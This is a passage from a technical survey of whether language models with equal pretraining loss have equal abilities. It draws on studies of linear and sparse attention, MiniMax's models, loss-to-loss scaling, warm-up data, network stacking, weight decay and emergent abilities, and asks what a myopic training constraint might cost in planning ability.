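### Lower perplexity and weaker lookup

A later part of *Physics of Language Models* reports both perplexity and performance on a simple multi-step task. It compares transformers with three kinds of linear model, testing every design with and without extra connections between neighbouring tokens. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and each was trained on at least 1 trillion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, all six linear versions had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the plain transformer, equivalent to a reduction in loss of 0.01 to 0.04 nats per token.

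The first task tested lookup alone. The prompt gave the birth years of five people, mixed with unrelated text, and the model had to give the first person's year. Without unrelated text, every model scored at least 99 per cent. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model scored 68 per cent, while both transformers of that size stayed above 97 per cent. With 4,000 tokens, the best linear model scored 50 per cent and the better transformer scored 95 per cent.

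Five names and years should fit easily in the linear models' memory. *Physics of Language Models* therefore suggests that the models had not learned to retain such details while reading other text, and that much longer training or better data might help. Lower perplexity did not reveal the weakness, and neither did a popular test in which the model must find an artificial sentence about a "special magic number". Such a sentence stands out, and with 500 tokens of text every model found it at least 99 per cent of the time.

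The second task added one step of reasoning. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then said only that each of three more people shared a birth year with someone in the first group. The model had to give the birth year of one person in the second group without writing out any reasoning. Almost every model scored within five percentage points of the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. The hybrids did not do the task reliably either.

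These low scores cannot show that the designs are equally good at two-step reasoning, because hardly any of the models had learned it. Experiments with small models and synthetic data designed to teach multi-hop lookup were more successful. A transformer with the extra connections quickly became almost perfect, while the linear models struggled to reach 99 per cent accuracy at even one or two hops. The linear models had difficulty from the first hop, so poor retrieval may explain much of it.

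### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax has published its experience with both linear and sliding-window attention in commercial models. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined full attention with a form of linear attention called Lightning Attention. MiniMax (2025) reports that this hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and long texts. Smaller hybrids had also seemed to match full attention.

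At a larger scale, MiniMax found that the hybrid had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning. The company built proxy tests for this weakness and adjusted the design until the hybrid seemed to match full attention on them. But it did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in larger models, or whether the hybrid had other, untested weaknesses. MiniMax gives no scores for the original deficits, so outsiders cannot tell how large they were or whether they involved planning.

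MiniMax used full attention in every layer of a later model, M2, which has 230 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for each token. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes trials that replaced some of the full attention with sliding windows. The engineers continued training partly trained models for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, using several mixtures of full and sliding-window attention. The table gives part of the comparison.

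| Stage and test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| **Before fine-tuning** | | |
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Common words, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Common words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| **After fine-tuning** | | |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| XBench-ds | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| τ²-Bench retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |

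MMLU and MATH consist of short questions, so a limited window is unlikely to hurt scores on them. In the common-words test, a model must find the words that occur most often in a long list. Both models did equally well at 32,000 tokens, but the one with the limited window fell 18 points behind at 128,000. It also lost 15 and 17.6 points on two translation tests that depend on material in the prompt.

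The results on agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, are harder to interpret. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service cases, the restricted model scored 11.5 points lower on telecom cases but 5.2 points higher on retail ones. It also scored 5 points higher on XBench-ds. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the restricted models were significantly worse on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens, while the differences on shorter tasks were small and in both directions. This pattern is more consistent with trouble finding distant information than with a general loss of planning.

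Some of the gaps may also be noise, since the comparison has no margins of error. On GAIA-103, a set of 103 questions, full attention led 53.4 per cent to 51.5, a difference of about two questions.

MiniMax reported benchmark scores for these models but not their average loss, so the comparison cannot show that a small loss penalty hid the damage. The sliding windows might have raised the loss noticeably. The scores do show that two models can perform almost identically on well-known tests of knowledge and mathematics and still differ greatly on long tasks.

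### The cost of converting a trained model

The M2 trials are also limited because the models had learned to use full attention before they were switched to sliding windows. MiniMax found that many of the patterns a model uses to retrieve or copy distant text form early in training, and that later training could hardly change them. Engineers could keep full attention in the parts of the network that depend on it, but MiniMax thought it nearly impossible to identify them all. A model trained with sliding windows from the start might have learned other ways to retrieve or copy distant text.

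Experiments on smaller models show that a conversion can greatly reduce accuracy. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) limited Llama-3.1-8B to a window of 256 tokens and tested it on questions about facts hidden in passages from books. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 60 to 15 per cent. Even with no added text, it fell from 74 to 55 per cent, so the converted model had lost more than its access to distant facts.

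The result also depends on what replaces full attention and how. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) converted two reasoning models, keeping full attention in one layer out of four. With sliding-window attention in the other layers, the models solved 17.4 and 51.0 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition questions. With linear attention in those layers and the study's own conversion procedure, they solved 92.0 and 93.8 per cent. A poor score after conversion is therefore weak evidence about models trained from the start with the same proportion of layers without full attention.

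### M3 and sparse attention

In June 2026, MiniMax moved away from full attention again with M3, which uses a new form of sparse attention. The model has about 428 billion parameters, of which MiniMax says about 23 billion are active for each token. MiniMax reports that at a context of 1 million tokens, M3 needs one twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token.

The design in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small selector scores the blocks, and each group of attention heads reads its own selection of 16, always including the current block. Each group can thus read at most 2,048 tokens at a time, but unlike with a sliding window, those tokens can come from anywhere in the text. The design fails only if the selector misses a block that matters.

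The selector learns by imitating the main attention, which already indicates which tokens are useful. The model uses full attention for the first 40 billion training tokens while the selector learns, then reads only the selected blocks.

The comparison with full attention used a 109-billion-parameter model, smaller than M3, and avoided two weaknesses of the M2 trials. The researchers trained one model with sparse attention from the start, and over 3 trillion tokens its average loss curve was nearly indistinguishable from that of the full-attention model. They also converted a full-attention model to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens and trained it for another 400 billion.

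| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The model that was sparse from the start did slightly worse than full attention on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It did better on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems that take several steps, and on HumanEval, which tests programming. The converted model did worse on all three, which again suggests that conversion itself reduces performance. But after extra training on long texts, the converted model almost equalled full attention on RULER at 128,000 tokens, with 72.1 against 72.0. On RULER's word-counting tasks, it was 1.35 points behind. M2's sliding-window variant had lost 18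 points on a similar task at that length.

This is the strongest evidence in the MiniMax documents that a large saving in attention need not harm multi-step performance. M3 can also carry out very long tasks. In one test described by MiniMax, it worked for about 24 hours to speed up a piece of graphics-processor code. It made 1,959 tool calls, and its best solution was the 145th of 147 it submitted. But MiniMax has not published results for an M3 with full attention, so nobody can tell whether sparse attention made such work harder. The company says in its announcement that sparse attention matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities", but doesn't name the exceptions. Lai and colleagues mention a remaining gap in long-context retrieval.

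They also compared the models' perplexity on agent tasks, including τ²-Bench, where the sliding-window version of M2 had done much worse on telecom cases. This time, they did not measure how often the models completed the tasks. On τ²-Bench, the model that was sparse from the start had a perplexity of 1.148, slightly better than the full-attention model's 1.155. On SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, it was slightly worse, at 1.218 against 1.216.

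The difference on SWE-bench is only about 0.0016 nats per token. But if the whole difference came from one token in a thousand, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 1.6 nats, about as much as if the model had to guess among five options it could previously tell apart. The other results give no reason to think this happened. To rule it out, MiniMax would have to have both models attempt the repairs and count how many each completed.

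## Whether models with equal loss have equal abilities

MiniMax's sparse-attention model roughly matched full attention on both average loss and benchmarks. Two studies of smaller models suggest that this is the usual result. They found that models trained on the same data to the same loss do about equally well on other tests, whatever their architecture. But neither study tested planning, and at least one training method greatly changes a model's score on mathematical word problems while barely changing its loss.

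### How loss on one text predicts loss on another

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The checkpoints came from the Llama and GPT families, which are transformers, and the Mamba family, which is recurrent. The main training sets were FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web text) and a version of the Pile without copyrighted material.

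For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on ordinary held-out text and the loss on the correct answers to nine sets of multiple-choice questions. When they plotted one loss against the other, the checkpoints from one training set-up fell along a curve:

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

The two $E$ terms are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach on the text and on the answers, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. If $\kappa$ were 1 and $K$ were 1.5, every 0.1 nat reduction in loss on the text would reduce loss on the answers by 0.15 nats. This relationship is called loss-to-loss scaling. More training moves a model along the curve relating the two losses. A change that affected the loss on the answers other than through the loss on the text would put the model on a different curve.

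Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed parts of the set-up to see whether the curve shifted. Changing the training data shifted it a lot. Replacing Llama with Mamba, or changing the tokenizer, usually shifted it only slightly. Model size, context length (from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens) and the optimization settings had almost no effect.

The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. The last two columns are averages over five of the question sets.

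| Training data | Loss on similar text, both models | Loss on correct answers, Llama | Loss on correct answers, Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

The effect of the training data is clearest in two Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4. Both had an average loss of 3.58 over five collections of text, but their losses on the correct answers differed by 0.74. With the training data fixed, switching between Llama and Mamba changed the loss on the answers by at most 0.16.

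The agreement between architectures is close but not exact. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the FineWeb-Edu models had losses of 5.73 for Llama and 5.27 for Mamba, despite equal loss on similar text. Mamba's loss was also lower in a smaller pair trained on the same data, by 0.36. Even the closest pair in the table, with a gap of 0.02, could differ greatly on rare questions.

### The perplexity-capability correspondence

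Lourie and colleagues generalize this result into a rule they call the perplexity-capability correspondence, under which "capabilities depend on pretraining loss alone" when the training data is fixed. The rule can hold even if no one can predict when an ability will appear. An ability may improve irregularly as loss falls, or even get worse for a while, as long as it does so in the same way for every design. A design that reaches each loss with less compute would then also reach each ability with less compute.

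Lourie and colleagues treat the rule as an assumption that researchers should check in each new comparison, and they demonstrate the check on pre-norm and post-norm transformers. Normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range, come before each block of computation in a pre-norm transformer and after it in a post-norm one. The team trained 128 pre-norm models at each of three sizes, from 4 million to 134 million parameters, with randomly chosen settings. They trained 1,151 post-norm models because that design was harder to tune. When they plotted accuracy on several multiple-choice tasks against loss, both designs followed the same trend. Models with randomly chosen depths and numbers of attention heads also fitted the rule.

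There are good reasons to expect models with equal loss to have similar abilities. A model can reach the irreducible loss only by giving every token its true probability, so any two models that reached it would make identical predictions on text like their training data. Models with equal but higher loss could still have similar abilities if they learn skills in roughly the same order, as Michaud and colleagues assume. But a constraint on training might change that order.

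### Why multiple-choice tests leave planning open

The two studies together used eleven sets of questions, covering school science, general knowledge, everyday physical and social reasoning, what pronouns refer to, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. Some questions may take several steps of inference, but the model is given the possible answers, so it never has to write a long answer in which an early choice depends on a later step.

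Small models would probably not show a difference on harder tests anyway. Lourie and colleagues say that the tasks for their check must show signal at small scales, and give ARC-Easy as an example. This requirement is sensible for models with at most 134 million parameters, but it excludes any ability that such models lack. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the Mamba models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than chance, even though their loss on the correct answers kept falling along the curve. *MoARa* (2026), which compares methods for training with less memory, reports two models that each scored within 0.3 percentage points of the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

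Planning tests would be harder still. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters failed Hanna and Ameisen's "an accountant" task. Pre-norm and post-norm models a tenth of that size would probably tie on it. The tie would fit the rule, but only because neither model could do the task.

A benchmark's overall score can also hide a decline in planning ability, as average loss can. Suppose 2 per cent of the questions need planning, and a constraint lowers accuracy on them from 85 to 25 per cent. The overall score falls by 1.2 points. If the benchmark has 2,000 questions and the model gets about 60 per cent right, the standard error of its score is 1.1 points, so nobody could be confident from comparing one pair of models that anything had changed.

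These studies also tested changes quite unlike myopic training. The Llama, Mamba, pre-norm and post-norm models were all trained in the ordinary way, which rewards computation at earlier positions that helps at later ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues deliberately limited their study to standard loss functions and conventional training, and say that new training methods might behave differently. So the results are good evidence that a developer can change the architecture without much effect on these common abilities at a given loss, but weak evidence about what happens when training no longer rewards preparing for later positions.

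### Different training data

Models with equal loss can have different abilities for several reasons. The simplest is that they learned from different data, a case Lourie and colleagues explicitly exclude from their rule. Recent experiments show that even a small difference in data can be enough.

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models briefly on sequences of stack operations. A stack is a list in which the last item added is the first removed, so adding A and B, removing one item and then adding C leaves A and C. The model had to write out the final contents, so it had to keep track of every change. This warm-up used about 1 per cent as many tokens as the training on FineWeb-Edu that followed.

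They then trained the models further, or fine-tuned them, on three tasks, each a set of multi-hop questions. The table gives F1 scores for the 135-million-parameter models, which measure how well the words in a model's answer match the correct answer. The scores are averaged over three training runs with three rounds of fine-tuning each.

| Question set | Without warm-up | With stack warm-up |
|---|---|---|
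| MuSiQue | 38.1 | 42.0 |
| HotpotQA | 41.3 | 43.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.4 | 51.2 |

The warm-up barely changed the loss on ordinary text. At 360 million parameters, the loss was slightly worse after the warm-up, but scores on MuSiQue and HotpotQA improved. This comparison used only one pretraining run of each kind. The gains came from questions in which each step depends on the one before, and scores did not consistently improve on questions that combine or compare independent facts.

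The type of data mattered more than the extra training. Shinnick and colleagues repeated the experiment with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed. The input sequences were the same and the loss on ordinary text was similar, but the models did worse on the multi-hop questions than models with no warm-up.

In *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), two models with 254 million parameters each had a different warm-up before training on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. One learned to continue logical proofs, and the other learned to continue sequences of matching brackets. Both reached a perplexity of 11.074, but the first averaged 87.4 per cent on 17 tests of language skills and the second 80.3 per cent. A third model, which had no warm-up, reached a perplexity of 11.183 and scored 77.3 per cent. The comparison with the third model may be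 too favourable to the warm-ups, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tests on which at least one warmed-up model had reached 80 per cent.

Loss sometimes improves along with ability. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a warm-up on patterns from grids whose cells change according to simple local rules. The warm-up lowered perplexity by 4 to 6 per cent in their main comparisons and raised the share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. However, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) lists many runs in several languages that ended up worse after a warm-up on bracket sequences, some by about 11 per cent.

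These results don't contradict the rule as Lourie and colleagues state it, because the warmed-up models had seen different data. But they show that the rule requires the training data to match closely, so a developer who adds 1 per cent of unusual data can no longer assume that equal loss means equal ability.

### Different solutions at equal loss

Models can also learn different things from the same data. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary training with a method that starts with a shallow network and deepens it in stages. At each stage, the method copies a block of layers from the middle of the network and inserts the copy next to the original. The method was meant to save time, since shallow networks train faster.

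The table compares ordinary models with grown models of the same final size. The comparison controls for data unusually well, because all the models with 1 billion parameters were trained on the same 500 billion tokens in the same order.

| Parameters | Loss, ordinary | Loss, grown | Mathematical word problems, ordinary | Mathematical word problems, grown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.996 | 1.999 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
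| 2 billion | 1.926 | 1.929 | 27.1 | 38.2 |
| 8 billion | 1.841 | 1.844 | 34.9 | 43.1 |

The grown models had slightly higher loss but scored 8 to 11 points more on the word problems. On questions that test remembered facts, the two kinds of model scored within a point of each other at every size. The training method therefore changed the ability to solve word problems much more than the ability to recall facts.

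Growing a network does not always help. Saunshi and colleagues also tried copying the last block of layers instead of the middle one. One such model with 1 billion parameters had a loss of 2.024 and scored 17.3 on the word problems. A model grown by copying the middle block scored 30.3 with a slightly higher loss of 2.028, so choosing between them by loss would have meant choosing the one that was worse at word problems.

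The copied layers remain similar to one another after training, so the network resembles one that runs the same layers several times. Saunshi and colleagues conjecture that this makes it easier to learn procedures that repeat a step. They tested this ability more directly with simple artificial tasks, and the grown models did much better with and without fine-tuning.

This is the strongest published counterexample among these studies, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention it as a possible exception to their findings. Ordinary training gave a loss 0.003 nats lower but a mathematics score about 10 points lower, which is the kind of hidden drop in ability that people worry about. The models trained on a mixture of filling gaps and continuing text, but Saunshi and colleagues report that the results also hold for ordinary next-token training. The main weakness of this evidence here is that word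 problems do not isolate planning, since they also require reading, arithmetic and multi-step reasoning, any of which could have improved.

The transformer and recurrent model that Li and Merrill compared, with their opposite strengths at equal loss, are another example.

### Differences that appear after fine-tuning

Even two models that make the same predictions can differ in how well they learn something new. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this with artificial text in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated the text themselves, so they knew the true probability of every word and could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then trained models to fill in hidden words, rather than continue text, until the models' loss was almost that low.

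They found three ways to get different results at almost the same loss:

- When training continued after the loss had stopped falling, the models kept getting better at later tasks.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones.
- Models did worse if their training included an extra objective designed to harm later performance without raising the loss.

To test the models, Liu and colleagues either fine-tuned them or trained a simple classifier on their hidden states. The models' predictions were already nearly identical, so the differences had to come from how they represented the text internally. Real language models are much further from the lowest possible loss, and Liu and colleagues did not claim that the effect was common in them.

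In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on real text. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, and developers commonly set it to 0.1. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models on 140 tokens per parameter, varying only weight decay.

| Weight decay | Loss after pretraining | Rise over the default |
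|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | – |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 0.0120 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 0.0976 |

They then fine-tuned each model on six sets of problems with written reasoning. Both models with higher loss did noticeably better than the default model, and the one with a weight decay of 0.3 did best. A penalty of nearly 0.1 nats is large for pretraining, so a developer who selected models by loss would have rejected the model with a weight decay of 1.0.

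Across the five groups of models that Han and colleagues trained, lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning, though each group had at most ten models. In the four groups with shorter training, a weight decay above 0.1 also gave the lowest loss. The conflict between minimizing loss and getting the best results after fine-tuning was therefore clearest in the models that trained for longest.

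Lourie and colleagues also varied weight decay, from 0.0001 to 1, and still saw a single trend, but they tested their models without fine-tuning. Their result and this one could both be right if weight decay has little effect on what a model can do at a given loss but a large effect on what it can learn from fine-tuning. Scale could also explain the difference, since they used much smaller models and fewer tokens per parameter.

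Fine-tuning can also hide differences between models. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compared small models with clearly different perplexities. After full fine-tuning, their scores on GLUE, a collection of language tests, were all between 50.0 and 53.1, and their order by score no longer matched their order by perplexity. A constrained model and an ordinary one that score the same after fine-tuning may still have had different abilities beforehand.

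### What a constraint on training would change

Myopic training uses the same data as ordinary training but rewards a different kind of computation, so the data cannot explain any difference between the resulting models. If small gains on common words offset the harm to words that need preparation, the myopic model would reach the same loss as the ordinary one through a different solution, and their abilities would differ before any fine-tuning.

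The right way to find differences in ability that average loss hides is to compare two models at the same loss. In the GPT-2 experiment by Wu and colleagues, for example, this would mean stopping the ordinary model's training when it reached the myopic model's final loss of 3.40 nats. If the two models then planned equally well, the constraint would only have increased the compute needed to reach that loss. If the myopic model planned worse, the constraint would have damaged planning in particular. The two models should be the same size, because Liu and colleagues found that larger models can do better than smaller ones at the same loss.

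A constraint on training could also change how well a model learns from fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning lets gradients from later positions reach earlier ones again, which gives the model a chance to learn the preparation it missed. Myopic fine-tuning still blocks those gradients, so it gives the model no incentive to prepare.

A later stage of ordinary training may not fully repair the damage. When Shinnick and colleagues moved the stack training from before the language data to after it, the average benefit on multi-hop questions disappeared, even at the best learning rate they tried. MiniMax also had difficulty changing retrieval patterns that had formed early. But neither group started from a myopic model, and preparing for later tokens may be easier to learn late than the abilities they studied.

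## What the emergence debate implies for a small penalty

Some abilities seem absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. If planning develops this way, a penalty of a few hundredths of a nat could determine whether a model can plan at all. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how real these jumps are. Some result from how researchers score answers, while others reflect sudden changes in what a model has learned, which can happen at different points in different training runs. None of the studies in this debate constrained planning, so any conclusions about a constrained model are inferences.

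### All-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion.

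Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mainly from how the tasks are scored. An exact-match score gives no credit unless every token is right, so steady gains on each token can look like a sudden jump. Small losses on each step compound over a long task in the same way.

They tested this on four sizes of GPT-3 with two tasks, multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest sizes. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. A small test can easily miss such low accuracy, since a model that solves one problem in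 200 has a 61 per cent chance of solving none in a test of 100.

The same pattern appeared in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under just two scores: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and no credit otherwise.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that accuracy can hide improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on correct answers fell in models whose accuracy had not yet risen. But they also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, which a lack of partial credit for long answers cannot explain.

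If the jumps in ability come from how tasks are scored, a constraint that slightly raises the loss on a task's tokens will slightly lower the score. For a model of any size, an extra 0.02 nats on each token of a five-token answer cuts the chance of a fully correct answer by about a tenth, for example from 60 to 54 per cent. This is reassuring only if the extra loss on those tokens is small. When planning-dependent tokens are rare, a penalty of 0.02 nats on the corpus average could come from several extra nats on each of these tokens, and the ability would then collapse under any scoring rule.

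### Abilities that wait for a certain loss

Other researchers found that some abilities stay at chance level even under gradual scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested each model throughout training on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then their scores began to climb.

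For MMLU and C-Eval, they repeated the analysis with two continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25 per cent. The models had therefore become less confident in wrong answers without learning the right ones. This weakens one argument against emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues had made several of LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, but a smooth Brier curve does not prove that an ability was developing all along.

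*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in toy models of several sizes. Larger models learned to recall earlier parts of their input after fewer training examples, but nearly all the models learned to do so at about the same loss.

Loss alone does not always set the threshold. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, found that smaller models could beat larger ones on C-Eval at the same training loss. On GSM8K, models trained with a constant learning rate did better at each loss than models whose learning rate fell over time. Du and colleagues saw a threshold on both tests, so the loss at which such an ability appears may depend on how developers train the model. They did not vary the training algorithm, which they name as a limitation.

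### A penalty of 0.02 nats on either side of a threshold

Du and colleagues also show how to turn a loss threshold into a model size. With a fixed amount of training data, loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model. If an ability appears only when the loss is below $\eta$, a model needs at least

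$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters to have it.

The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted include an $\alpha$ of 0.3478. For a training set of 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of Chinchilla's, they give an $L_\infty$ (the irreducible loss plus the data term) of about 1.892 nats. Suppose that a planning ability appears all at once when the loss falls below 2.06 nats, and that a constraint adds 0.02 nats at every model size.

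| Parameters | Loss, ordinary | Loss, constrained | Ordinary model can plan | Constrained model can plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.250 | 2.270 | No | No |
| 10 billion | 2.053 | 2.073 | Yes | No |
| 70 billion | 1.974 | 1.994 | Yes | Yes |

The same penalty raises the smallest size at which a model can plan from 8.8 to 12.7 billion parameters. Models between those sizes, such as one with 10 billion parameters, lose the ability entirely. The penalty makes no difference at 1 billion parameters, where models cannot plan anyway, or at 70 billion, where they still can.

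This result depends on the ability arriving all at once. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, scores climbed gradually after the threshold. Suppose instead that accuracy rises by 1 percentage point for every 0.01 nats that loss falls below 2.06. The ordinary 10-billion-parameter model is then only 0.7 points above chance, so that is all the constrained model can lose. At 70 billion parameters, the penalty lowers accuracy by 2 points. If ability rises this gradually, a small penalty does little harm at any size.

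The example also assumes that both models have the same threshold, as they would if equal loss always meant equal ability. But a constraint that made planning harder to learn could lower the loss a model must reach before it can plan. If the constrained model had to reach 2.00 nats instead of 2.06, it would need about 57 billion parameters instead of 12.7 billion. A shift in the threshold could matter far more than the penalty, and a developer could not detect it from the loss.

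### Sudden learning within a single run

Following individual models through training provides evidence that some abilities do arrive all at once. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each of five sizes. One task is to continue a repeated sequence. The model sees the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and must predict 9. In the run they plot, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

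When the leap occurred, several attention heads that had been spreading their attention almost evenly switched to definite patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to the token to be copied. To test whether this change caused the new ability, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the leap and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance on the tasks they tested, so the earlier checkpoint already had most of the other computation it needed.

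The probability of the correct token is continuous, but it can still hide early progress. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is a gain of 6.9 nats, yet it would be invisible on a linear scale. The attention results are therefore stronger evidence of a sudden change than the probability curve. The tasks were also simple, and the main results come from single prompts.

The repetition task takes two cooperating steps. One head records at each position which token came before, and a later position uses that record to find what to copy. Rofin and colleagues found that myopic models did worse than ordinary ones on another task that takes two cooperating steps. Myopic training might therefore delay or prevent this kind of sudden improvement, although nobody has tested this in the Pythia models.

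Longer texts make such patterns harder to find. In a second experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to predict how rows of coloured cells change under simple local rules. With short rows, the models learned steadily. As the rows grew longer, the loss stayed flat for longer before it dropped, and with 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 training steps. When they directed the models' attention to the relevant cells, learning began almost at once, even at that length. If planning over a long document needs such attention patterns, it may be one of the abilities models learn late.

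Measuring loss on separate groups of tokens may not reveal every sudden change. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes groups whose smoothly falling loss hid sudden changes. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The changes became visible only when the researchers split each group's loss by the direction in which the network's weights were moving. Several skills can contribute to the same prediction, so gradual gains in some may hide a sudden gain in another.

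Some abilities also appear and disappear during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models kept switching between different ways of generalising, even when the score was the difference in probability between right and wrong answers. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable over the same period. Comparing a constrained model with an ordinary one at a single checkpoint could therefore show a difference that would have disappeared a little later.

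### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from random variation between runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 random seeds for each design, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size. A study with a single run per size would probably have reported that jump as emergence.

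The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring did not cause the clusters.

They then looked for the same effect in a pretrained language model. Training hundreds of large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions in various proportions. They did this 80 times for each proportion. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, some models scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. When they used the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the model learned the format in every run.

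The loss on MMLU answers also split into clusters across the 80 runs, but the training loss had a smooth distribution with a single peak. The average loss therefore did not show that some models lacked an ability that others had. A constraint could produce a similar hidden difference, although this one arose by chance between models with the same design and data. But answering in the right format is a much simpler ability than planning, and a model with freshly reset layers may not behave like one trained from scratch.

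In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two grammatical rules equally well, so training loss on those examples could not favour the correct rule. Most six-layer models applied the correct rule to every new sentence, but some applied the wrong one every time. Whether a model learns a plan that helps only in situations unlike the training text could also depend on luck.

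The Pythia results are consistent with this. Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, and those that did learned it at very different times. All ten runs at 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

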